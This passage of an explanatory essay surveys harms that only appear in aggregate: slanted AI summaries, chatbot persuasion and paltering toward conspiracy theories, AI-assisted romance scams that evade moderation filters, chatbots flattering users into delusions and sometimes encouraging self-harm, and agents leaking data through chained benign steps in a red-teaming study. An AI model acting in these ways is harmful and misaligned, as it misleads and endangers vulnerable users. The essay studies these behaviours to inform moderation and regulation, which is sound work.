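The labels are also crude, because the software gives the same label to a sentence that asserts something and one that denies it. "Russian hack dnc" is one of the most frequent labels to appear in the co-shared articles but not the controls. It refers to the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee, which Russian hackers did carry out. The label turned up in fake news largely because fake-news sites kept disputing that they had. Goel and colleagues call the labels only "potentially misleading".

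*The Hill* ran the headline "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". Readers could assume that vaccinated people were the main spreaders, although the article reported that experts were urging more vaccination to curb transmission. Linguists would call this a quantity implicature. Someone who asks who came to the party and hears "Amy and Bonnie" similarly assumes that nobody else came.

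Other articles were harmless when they came out. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that faulty postal ballots could affect elections, and eight years later people shared the article as evidence that the 2020 election was rigged. In August 2020 the *Washington Post* published a history piece about a plot to use postal ballots against Abraham Lincoln in 1864. Among users who had shared fake news about voter fraud, it was the most shared of the paper's 99 articles on the subject. When a postal worker in West Virginia pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud, one user posted the local report with the comment "But but but this would never really happen!!!" The report was correct, but one guilty plea is almost no evidence of widespread fraud.

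Any harm the Lincoln article did came from who shared it, when, and alongside what, so rewording it would not have helped. Goel and colleagues believe that users repurpose mainstream news strategically, and the tweets they quote support this. But co-sharing doesn't reveal motives, and some people who shared the article may simply have been interested in history.

### Slanted answers from AI systems

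A chatbot that summarises a report chooses what to include and what to put first, as a journalist does, and it can slant the summary without being asked to. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compares two summaries of a South African study. The human one states that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The model's version describes "a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". The second phrase is true of most sausages, but here it makes an ordinary fact sound alarming.

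Such cases may not be typical. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet produced from articles by 15 news outlets across the political spectrum. The summaries were broadly accurate, less politically biased and less negative than the articles, so these systems seem to tone news down by default.

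Giannouris and colleagues tested how models' summaries change when the models are given an incentive to persuade. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once in the role of an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more customers. The researchers never told the models to deceive.

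The models still included nearly everything. With a goal to serve, they mentioned 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% without one. But the goal changed how they presented the facts. Across all pairings of a favourable fact with an unfavourable one, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often. The wording also became more favourable. For example, a charge of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900". A judge model scored the wording of each stated fact as 1 if it helped the institution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt, and the average rose by 0.20. This is roughly equivalent to changing the wording of one of the six facts in each summary from neutral to favourable.

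The effect was strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance. For most models it was close to zero in legal scenarios, perhaps because legal writing in the training data is more cautious. Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were reliably more neutral.

The very low rate of omission is probably due partly to the study's design. A model given six short facts has little reason to drop any, whereas someone writing a real brochure has hundreds to choose from and must leave most of them out. The researchers could measure the slant only because they had the full list of facts and a neutral summary by the same model, neither of which is available to a moderator who receives one finished summary.

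In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of selection changes people's minds. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had an AI summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary drew on the results below it and added no new information.

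People who saw a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and people who saw a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The summary of harms also made people less willing to consume it, while the summary of benefits had no clear effect on willingness. These are small to moderate shifts after a few minutes' browsing, and participants had the other side of the argument on the same page. Some of the material contained factual errors, which the researchers corrected afterwards, so the experiment is better evidence for the effect of selection than for the effect of true statements.

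### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can also keep choosing facts for as long as the user keeps talking. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on this. Nearly 77,000 British adults stated their view on a political issue, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, and stated their view again.

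The researchers gave the models eight strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than one point. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

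Most of the claims were accurate by a generous standard. A fact-checking model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, scored each claim out of 100, and 81% met the threshold of 50. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%.

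The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The errors look like a by-product of trying to produce so many facts.

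Facts persuade people of true things as well. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied conversations in which a chatbot argues people out of conspiracy theories, removing one feature at a time. Halving the length of the replies, announcing that the AI was trying to change people's minds, or replacing the conversation with a single message made little difference. Only forbidding the chatbot to use evidence and factual arguments substantially weakened the effect.

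Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to argue for something false using only true claims. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

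| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

A single added instruction to be accurate made the chatbot about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected how well it debunked them. Part of this reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by nearly 8 points in the rest.

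Costello and colleagues explain the remaining effect as paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They argue that the truth of each claim (local truth) guarantees much less about the truth of the conclusion (global truth) than people assume. A chatbot can mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s, then a real gap in the official records, and let the user connect them. A few of the claims were still false, so true statements may not account for the whole rise in belief. However, belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims.

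In a further experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points with 41% of its claims false, Grok 4 by 21 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points with 89% false. Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims and was at least as persuasive as the other two, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

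All of these chatbot experiments used paid volunteers, who had a reason to stay in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a dense political argument with a machine. Among people who did sit through one, about 40% of GPT-4o's influence remained a month later. Rand co-wrote all three chatbot studies and the Facebook one, so it would be useful for an unconnected group to replicate the main results.

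Belief in the conspiracy theories was easy to reverse. After people talked with the first two versions of GPT-4o, a second chatbot rebutted the many false claims those versions had made, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. If the first chatbot makes only true claims, the second has no false ones to rebut and must instead work out what the first left out.

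## Conversations and tasks in which every step is acceptable

A chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory has to mention the theory, but a romance-baiting scammer can chat for weeks without mentioning money. The scammer contacts a stranger, often with a text that seems meant for somebody else, and gradually becomes a friend or romantic partner. The scammer then suggests investing in cryptocurrency on a platform that their employers control. The victim sees some early profits, pays in more and loses it all.

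Many of the criminal groups behind these scams run compounds in Southeast Asia staffed by trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. The insiders included 115 low-level workers, most of whom had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust. Senior colleagues took over when it was time to ask for money.

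All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT at work, mainly to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies. A request to make a text message sound warmer looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or from someone writing to a date. The insiders said the scam groups hadn't automated the whole job mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the AI.

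Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do a scammer's job by building a chatbot that texted like a person, with typos and delays. For a week, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp every day with a human partner and the chatbot, without knowing that one of them was a chatbot. Both partners followed a friendly agenda based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of the participants, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also reported trusting the chatbot more.

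With so few participants, that difference is about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can win a stranger's trust, but not that it does so better than a professional scammer.

### Why the filters missed the scams

The researchers then tested whether moderation tools would detect such conversations. For ethical reasons they couldn't send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering only the first contact and the trust-building. Experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote tax scam conversations, online shopping scam conversations and ordinary chats. Three tools checked every message, and a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation.

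| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Gressel and colleagues found that every one of the romance-baiting flags was a false positive, so OpenAI's 18.8% is not a partial success. In one case the tool flagged "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. Such errors add up in a long conversation. Each dialogue had roughly 280 messages, so a tool that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,300 at random would flag about 19% of the dialogues.

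The tools failed for two reasons. First, OpenAI's service and Perspective look for abuse and have no category for fraud or manipulation, so they missed even the tax scams, which are full of obvious threats and urgent demands. Adding a category could fix that. Second, the early messages in romance-baiting are innocuous. Llama Guard 3 has categories that cover fraud and caught nearly all the tax scams, but it caught none of the romance-baiting. A new category for manipulation would do little to help it flag a message asking how somebody's exam went.

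Gressel and colleagues suggest software that monitors a conversation over time for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investments. They didn't test this, and the AI company may never see the talk of investments, because a human takes over before the request for money. The company would then see only an affectionate correspondence, which is usually genuine.

### Long conversations with chatbots

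Unlike a scam, a conversation with a chatbot can become harmful without anyone planning it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a pattern he has noticed in prime numbers. The chatbot calls the idea interesting, and the next day calls it original. Each reply goes only slightly further than the one before, but three weeks later the man believes he has broken the world's encryption, and the chatbot is helping him write to the authorities.

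OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges part of this problem. It explains that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. A moderator could catch that answer by reading it alone, but would find it harder to object to a reply that is only a little too encouraging. The post also gives the example of a hypothetical user who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might respond with curiosity and so reinforce the belief.

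Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users might be at risk. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have had these problems anyway. OpenAI cautions that the estimates are uncertain because such cases are so rare. In OpenAI's own tests, its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

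Some families and users blame the chatbot. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of addiction, delusions and suicide. A court would have to test these claims. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots had written to 19 users who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' labels about 78% of the time in a sample of 560.

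The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, restated the user's thoughts in an understanding way in 36.3%, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Some of the chatbots' behaviour would be welcome in other conversations. Restating what someone has said is a normal part of listening well, and a student with a good idea may deserve to hear that it matters.

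The user and the chatbot also seemed to encourage each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This doesn't prove that romantic messages kept people talking, since people in love with a chatbot would presumably talk to it more anyway.

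Some replies were unacceptable by themselves. In response to the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in about 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. It also sometimes encouraged violence against others, though the paper gives the rate as 17% in one place and 33% in another. A good filter that checked only the chatbot's reply could catch many of these responses, but it would be much less likely to stop the thousands of flattering ones around them.

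The participants came forward because they had been harmed, so these rates describe conversations that went badly wrong, not typical ones. The study also had no comparison group, and many other people may have received the same flattery from GPT-4o without being harmed.

### The effect of a longer history

In *DelusionEval*, the same research group (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the length of a conversation itself makes chatbots behave worse. They gave 589 excerpts from 18 users' chats to a range of older and newer models, including GPT-4o. Each model read the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which another model judged. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with only the excerpt as history, and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added. Some conversations were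 too short to supply those messages, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same cases.

The replies might have worsened only because the model was imitating earlier bad ones, so the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Adding 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional content, such as claims to be sentient, by about 4 percentage points, and the rate of expressions of affection or partnership by about 6. It also made models about 4 points less likely to discourage harm, and had no clear effect on flattery.

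On the excerpts chosen to test for delusional content, GPT-5.4 produced it in 15.6% of replies, GPT-4o in 50.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. More capable models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or partnership about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the original conversations, 86.2% of the replies to the same messages contained delusional content. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, yet its rate on the second attempt was 50.3%. The researchers picked excerpts in which the original replies were bad, so new replies would probably look better even from an identical model. The real product may also have had instructions and memories of earlier chats that the test lacked. On the other hand, the test makes each model continue a conversation that another model has already led astray, and a more careful model might never have let it develop that way.

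In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate how common such conversations are in ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. About 0.076% of the conversations, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, the software found signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. The second figure also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing it by the first would not give a rate of actual harm.

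Claude seldom caused these problems by making up facts. Most often it agreed with what the user already believed, and in most of the patterns the researchers found, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In some conversations about supposed surveillance, Claude responded to ordinary coincidences with "CONFIRMED", and a moderator could recognise that as a bad answer. The problem was less obvious when users had Claude write their romantic messages, and tell them when to send them, over 50 to 100 exchanges. Drafting one text message is ordinary help, but some users who sent Claude's messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

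Users' ratings are a poor guide to the problem because people rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than average. The study examined each conversation separately, so it would miss a dependence that grew over a month of short chats. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI now has ChatGPT carry brief safety notes from one conversation to another in rare high-risk cases.

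### Writing assistants that lean to one side

An AI system can also influence people who aren't talking to it. Many email programs and word processors suggest how to finish a sentence, and the writer presses a key to accept. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. These people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's view (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*), and more likely to express that view in a survey afterwards.

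Members of the same group, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total and published them in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, either alone, with suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, or after reading a list of the assistant's arguments. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing alone. The list had a weaker effect. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions.

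The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded the participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. People who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group didn't. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference.

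Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest how this can happen. Two participants said they read the first few suggestions in full, agreed with them, and then accepted later ones without reading to the end. They still felt in control of what they wrote.

It isn't clear why opinions changed. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had just written, or the assistant's arguments may have been fresh in their minds when they answered the survey. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't show whether the effect would fade within days or grow with daily use of the same assistant.

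A moderator who saw one of these suggestions would see a normal argument for standardised testing, which any fair assistant might also produce. The slant becomes visible only across many suggestions. Suppose that a fair assistant favours testing in half of its suggestions and a slanted one in nine out of ten. A single favourable suggestion is then only 1.8 times as likely to come from the slanted assistant as from the fair one. But a set of 20 suggestions, of which 18 are favourable, is about 1,600 times as likely to come from the slanted one:

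(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1,600

This calculation assumes that the suggestions are independent of what the user is writing, which isn't true of real assistants. Even a fair assistant will give favourable suggestions to someone who opens an essay by praising standardised tests, because its job is to continue the essay. An auditor would therefore have to compare how the assistant continues essays that begin on opposite sides.

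### Agents that carry out ordinary requests

An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out tasks, such as looking up orders or sending emails. Its steps can combine into harm even when the user's request is reasonable. *X-AgentRed*, a study from Meta (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a simulated case in which a user asks an agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The task calls for twelve steps across four services. The agent checks the charges and refunds, finds the order and the support ticket, and posts its summary in the team's channel. An outside debt-collection company can also read that channel, so it now has the customer's contact details, purchases, payment records and internal notes about the case.

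Each lookup was reasonable, and the summary would have been fine in a private channel. Someone who read only the summary couldn't tell it was a leak. This case would be easier to prevent than a romance-baiting scam, because the agent, or a check on its final step, would only need to find out who can read the channel before posting personal data there.

Jung and colleagues designed a program to search for such failures in a simulated set of 30 services with 914 functions. The program first identified which actions make others possible. For example, a document must be created before it can be shared. It then linked actions into chains ending in one that could do harm, and wrote an ordinary-sounding request based on each chain. A simulated user sent follow-up requests, adapted to the agent's answers, until harm occurred or the conversation reached a limit.

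The researchers ran 250 scenarios on each of four agents. Two language models then judged whether serious harm had occurred and whether all the user's requests had been benign. In the main results, a scenario counts as harmful only if both judges agreed.

| Agent | Both judges find harm | Claude Opus 5 finds harm | GPT-5.6 Sol finds harm | At least one judge finds harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 16.4% | 19.6% | 28.4% |
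| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 28.8% | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.0% | 23.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 52.8% | 39.6% | 60.8% |

The results depend heavily on which model is judging. If one judge's verdict were enough, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 would nearly quadruple, and half of the scenarios run on GPT-5.6 Sol would count as harmful. Claude Opus 5 was the stricter judge for every agent except the one from its own maker, Anthropic. This exception might reflect favouritism, though the judges differed by only eight scenarios on that agent. The researchers read all 192 cases that both judges called harmful and found no sign that their program had learned to trick the judges. They don't report how often people agree with the verdicts, so it's hard to tell which column is most accurate.

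These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use. The program built the scenarios to go wrong, by adding details like the shared channel, and another language model simulated all the services. The comparison between agents is also rough, since each figure comes from a single run.

The study is more informative about when the harm appears. Both judges found evidence of harm in the agent's response to the opening request in only 1.1% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% by the end. The judges had read the whole record, so a moderator who saw only the opening might have noticed even less. Longer planned chains weren't consistently more harmful, though. Jung and colleagues suggest this may be because each additional step gives the agent's safety checks another chance to detect a problem.

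## Repeated exposure to acceptable posts

Unlike a chatbot's replies, which all come from one system, the posts in a social media feed come from thousands of people who don't know one another. Whether those posts add up to something harmful depends largely on the software that selects what each user sees.

That software, a recommendation system, predicts which posts will hold a user's attention and shows more of them. Suppose two girls join a video app, and at first 3% of the videos each of them sees are about dieting. The first girl watches these for as long as she watches anything else. The second watches them 20% longer. Every night the app adjusts the mix in proportion to the viewing time that each kind of video attracted. If p is the share of diet videos and r is how long a girl watches them relative to other videos, the next day's share is:

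new p = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

For the first girl, r is 1, so the share stays at 3%. For the second, r is 1.2, and the share reaches 16% after ten days and 54% after twenty, without her searching for a diet or anyone at the company deciding that she should go on one. Real systems use many more signals and deliberately mix in other subjects, so the share doesn't usually keep growing like this. The same kind of adjustment also brings a keen cook more recipes, which is why people like these systems.

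A moderator who checked the videos in the second girl's feed one by one might find nothing to remove. A video about a low-calorie lunch is fine for most viewers, and any harm depends on who is watching and how many such videos they see. Checking the history of the account that posted it wouldn't help, because the moderator would only find more videos like it. The moderator would have to look at everything one viewer receives, which the platform has on record because it put the feed together.

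### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In the months before her death, she had viewed thousands of posts about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression "and the negative effects of online content", according to *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented her family.

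Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which Molly had not requested. He also said the sites gave a limited and irrational view "without any counterbalance of normality", a criticism of the mix of posts rather than any one post. He concluded that the material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

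Meta's head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, told the inquest she believed the vast majority of the posts were safe. She conceded two of those shown in court would have broken Instagram's rules. Pinterest's head of community operations admitted his site had not been safe at the time. The coroner's independent expert, a child psychologist, said the material would have made Molly feel more hopeless, and that he had slept badly for weeks after seeing it.

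Some of the posts were harmful on their own. Walker described some as particularly graphic and said that some romanticised self-harm, so stricter rules for single posts could have removed part of what Molly saw. Meta has since changed its policies. But almost any rules would allow someone to post that they feel hopeless, and they should, because depressed people need to be able to say so.

"More than minimal" is also a low threshold. Walker did not find that Molly would have lived without the posts, and an inquest can't compare her with a girl who had the same illness but saw different posts.

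Two weeks later, Walker sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government and four companies. According to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022), he recommended that the government consider age checks, separate platforms for children and adults, and the use of algorithms to provide content. The recipients had 56 days to reply and could decline to act if they explained why.

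### Instagram and body image

Meta has studied the question with far more teenagers. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story from October 2025, describes the company's internal study. During the 2023–24 school year, researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then sampled by hand the posts these teenagers saw over three months.

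The researchers looked for posts close to eating-disorder material, meaning posts that prominently showed chests, buttocks or thighs, contained explicit judgements of body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram does not ban such posts. They made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, and 3.3% of what the others saw. For someone who scrolls through 200 posts a day, that is 21 posts instead of about 7. The 223 were a fifth of the sample, but if all participants saw the same number of posts, they received 43% of the exposure.

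The same teenagers also saw about twice as much content that Meta classifies as mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering (27% of the posts they saw, compared with 13.6%).

Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. This did not greatly surprise the researchers, because the tools were designed to find violations of Instagram's rules and Meta had only recently started building an algorithm for this material. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how hard the posts are to recognise. Some of the posts would worry any careful reader, and the researchers put a content warning on their own report. A new classifier could presumably learn to recognise a close-up of somebody's thighs, but it couldn't tell from the picture how many similar posts a girl had already seen that day.

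The researchers also wrote that they could not establish "the causal direction of these findings". The posts may make teenagers unhappy with their bodies, or teenagers who are already unhappy may seek out such posts, and the system then supplies more. If both happen, a small difference in how unhappy two teenagers are would grow.

Jenny Radesky, a professor of paediatrics at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust. She thinks the study supports the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content, and she points out that much of what people see comes from the feed and not from searches. Deliberate searching is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but a teenager can also steer a feed by pausing on certain pictures. Meta could settle the matter by cutting these posts for a randomly chosen half of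 a large group and checking whether that half felt better than the other half.

Meta said the study showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers.

### Limits on repetition

YouTube acted on this kind of risk before Meta finished its study. In November 2023 YouTube announced that it was limiting repeated recommendations, to teenagers in the United States, of some videos that might be "innocuous as a single video". The limits covered three categories:

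- videos that compare physical features and idealise some types over others;
- videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights;
- videos that show social aggression, such as intimidation and fights without contact.

YouTube said it did this because teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they see repeated messages about ideal standards. A committee of outside experts in fields such as child development and children's media helped choose the categories.

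YouTube later applied the limits worldwide and doubled the number of categories, according to its *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*. The new categories are videos that portray teenagers as cruel or encourage them to ridicule others, videos that portray delinquency or negative behaviour, and videos with unrealistic or bad financial advice. Financial advice is an odd addition to limits on repeated viewing, since a teenager can lose money after watching one video.

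These limits still depend on a classifier that recognises each category, but its mistakes do less harm than if YouTube deleted videos. A boy who likes weightlifting sees fewer weightlifting videos than he would choose, but the videos stay up. YouTube doesn't say in either of its accounts how many videos count as too many, or whether teenagers felt better afterwards. It was in a good position to find out whether they did, because it introduced the limits in one country before the others and could have compared them.

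Meta began testing similar limits on Instagram in 2026. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) gives posts about nutrition, weightlifting and coping with anxiety as examples. The company thinks such posts can be helpful, but wants to balance them with other content.

### Vaccine hesitancy on Facebook

Acceptable posts can also accumulate in adults' feeds. In 2021 Facebook's researchers studied comments that the company's software had tagged as vaccine hesitancy. Many of the comments broke no rules. Someone who asks whether a vaccine's side effects are worse than expected is asking a fair question and may get a useful answer.

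The early findings suggested that a large amount of content that broke no rules might be causing harm in some communities, where it had an echo chamber effect, according to a *Washington Post* report that the Sun Journal also carried. The researchers divided Facebook's American users, groups and pages into 638 segments and found that 10 of them contained half of the vaccine-hesitant content. If the segments were equal in size, such content was about 32 times as common in those 10 as in the average segment.

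This shows where the content was, but not how it affected people. People who distrust vaccines tend to join the same groups, so the clustering could exist even if the posts persuaded nobody. The document also didn't explain how Facebook had defined the segments. If the researchers grouped people by shared interests, the grouping itself produced some of the concentration.

The experiments on vaccine headlines don't settle the question either, because they didn't test what happens when someone reads fifty such posts among friends who all agree with them.

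### Cumulative harm in British and European law

Section 234 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* describes this kind of harm. Harm may be physical or psychological, and may arise from the nature of content, the fact of its dissemination or "the manner of its dissemination". It includes "cumulative harm", which can arise when a person repeatedly encounters one kind of content, or encounters it in combination with another kind. The section mentions algorithms as one possible cause, and it covers content from many users as well as from one. The second girl's feed could fit this definition even if every video in it were acceptable.

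However, the definition creates no duty by itself. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that services must protect all users from illegal content, but only under-18s from legal content that is harmful.

Ofcom, the regulator, issues codes of practice with measures that services can take to comply. Under its first codes for children, which took effect in July 2025, riskier services should keep content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations, and give less prominence to some milder kinds, such as content that shames people for their bodies. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) records that the government received draft amendments on 16 November 2026. Services have to sort posts into categories before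 they can apply measures like these, so a service whose tools miss 98.5% of the relevant posts can limit only the other 1.5%.

The EU's Digital Services Act focuses more on the service as a whole. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services and algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being among these risks. A regulator can therefore question how a feed works without first finding a post that should have come down. Each company assesses its own risks first, though independent auditors then check its work.

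The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Meta would change how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook as part of a legal settlement with 47 US states over claims of social media addiction.

### Whether these laws cover chatbots

A chatbot can give one person the same message every evening for months, even though it has no feed of other people's posts. Eight in ten UK children now use chatbots, and some turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

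At the end of 2026, the Online Safety Act covers only some of these services. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the act can apply to a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share content, but not to a standalone chatbot that only generates its own answers and has no sharing function. When Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images created by the chatbot Grok, it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

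On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing this gap, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government is asking only how to close it. But the proposals concern illegal content, so they would cover a chatbot that encouraged a girl to kill herself but probably not one that agreed with her every night that she ought to lose weight.

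Britain also plans to ban social media for under-16s from spring 2027, according to *New rules to protect children online* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026). A ban would end their exposure to everything in those feeds, including helpful posts. Stanciuc reported in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (2026) that the government's wider restrictions would probably extend to chatbots.

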